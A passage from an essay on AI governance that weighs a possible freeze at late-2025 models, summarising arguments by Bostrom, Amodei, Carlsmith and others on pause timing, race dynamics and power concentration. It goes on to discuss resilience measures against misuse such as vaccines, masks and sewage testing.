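Bostrom's advice on when to pause may be the part of his paper most relevant to a freeze at late-2025 models. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the first systems capable of becoming superintelligent exist, because researchers can then test those systems directly. In many cases he would move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Amodei similarly thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Neither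 argument holds for misuse if thieves can steal the finished system during the pause, or if a weaker model is already enough to make a pathogen.

### Carlsmith's case for being able to stop

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) is more favourable to delay. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants governments and companies to be able to slow or stop AI development if the evidence requires it. He thinks a wiser civilisation would probably delay superintelligence by at least several years.

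Carlsmith's calculation assumes that individuals have a 0.75 per cent yearly chance of dying, that something other than AI has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of destroying civilisation's future, and that safe superintelligence would remove both dangers. For people alive today, another year of delay is then still worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For humanity's long-term survival, a reduction of more than 0.1 points is enough. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve such reductions for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. He also criticises supporters of restraint who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety, since the other dangers continue in the meantime.

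Carlsmith thinks AI could raise the risk of a biological catastrophe during a slowdown, as more people gain access to dangerous abilities. He sees this as a reason for any pause to come earlier. This reasoning favours a freeze at late-2025 models over a later one, provided those models are not already dangerous enough to raise that risk.

He is also less pessimistic than many people about whether rivals could hold back. In his example, extinction has a 50 per cent chance if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its competitor does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. The first country does better by racing if its competitor is racing, but if the competitor holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10 per cent to 50, so it has a strong reason to hold back too. This reasoning works only if both governments believe the numbers, because one that dismisses the danger will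 race whatever the other does.

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve a company's model without controlling it, much as aviation regulators approve aircraft. Rival countries have no neutral body they would trust with the details of their best systems, so an international scheme might push them towards a single shared project or enforcement by one dominant military power. Democracies could also lose a lead to authoritarian governments, and methods that improved during a pause could cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

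Those methods also limit how long a pause could last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. He therefore expects restraint to be most useful for a few years, and thinks trying never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake and impossible to sustain. On this view, the main loss from the freeze would be a few years of benefits.

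### Whether defences could replace both

A society might avoid many of these losses if it could withstand misuse instead of preventing it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what models can do. If they are right, society would lose less in the first years of the freeze than the models' abilities suggest, and defenders would have more time to prepare than forecasts of rapid change imply.

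The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a related case against restrictions on what companies may release. It responds to a critic who thinks that AI's unpredictable new abilities, especially in biology and hacking, justify such measures. The essay describes the downsides of extraordinary intervention and proposes ways to improve resilience without it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, which would overturn the assumption that its effects will arrive slowly. If that happens, defences that take a decade to build will be too late.

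Defences are most promising against attacks on software, which defenders can repair, and least promising against Bostrom's easy bomb.

An engineered pandemic lies between these cases. Suppose 100 people catch a new virus and the number infected doubles every five days. After 100 days, that number has doubled 20 times, to about 105 million. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, aims to develop a vaccine against a new disease within 100 days. The first authorised COVID-19 vaccines took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, and manufacturing enough doses took much longer. A faster vaccine could save a great many people but would come too late to stop this outbreak.

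Defences that work before anyone has identified the virus could make the vaccine useful. If good masks and cleaner indoor air slowed the doubling to every ten days, about 102,000 people would be infected after 100 days instead of 105 million. Regular tests of sewage might reveal the outbreak sooner, and they monitor a whole city without identifying anyone. Checks on DNA orders identify customers, but far fewer people order DNA than use chatbots. For a virus like this one, such measures could replace much of the protection that caps and monitoring offer. But an attacker could choose a virus that spreads faster or stays hidden for longer, or release several at once. No country has yet built all of these defences on the necessary scale.

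Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that people invest too little in making society more robust, because the benefits are spread widely while the costs fall on whoever invests. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and contain little about what to do when prevention fails. Mengesha proposes commitments made in advance, shared procedures and permanent bodies for coordinating a response, like those that exist for nuclear accidents and pandemics.

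A freeze would deny defenders stronger models, which could slow the development of vaccines and software fixes. It would have less effect on masks, ventilation and sewage testing, which mainly need money, factories and workers.
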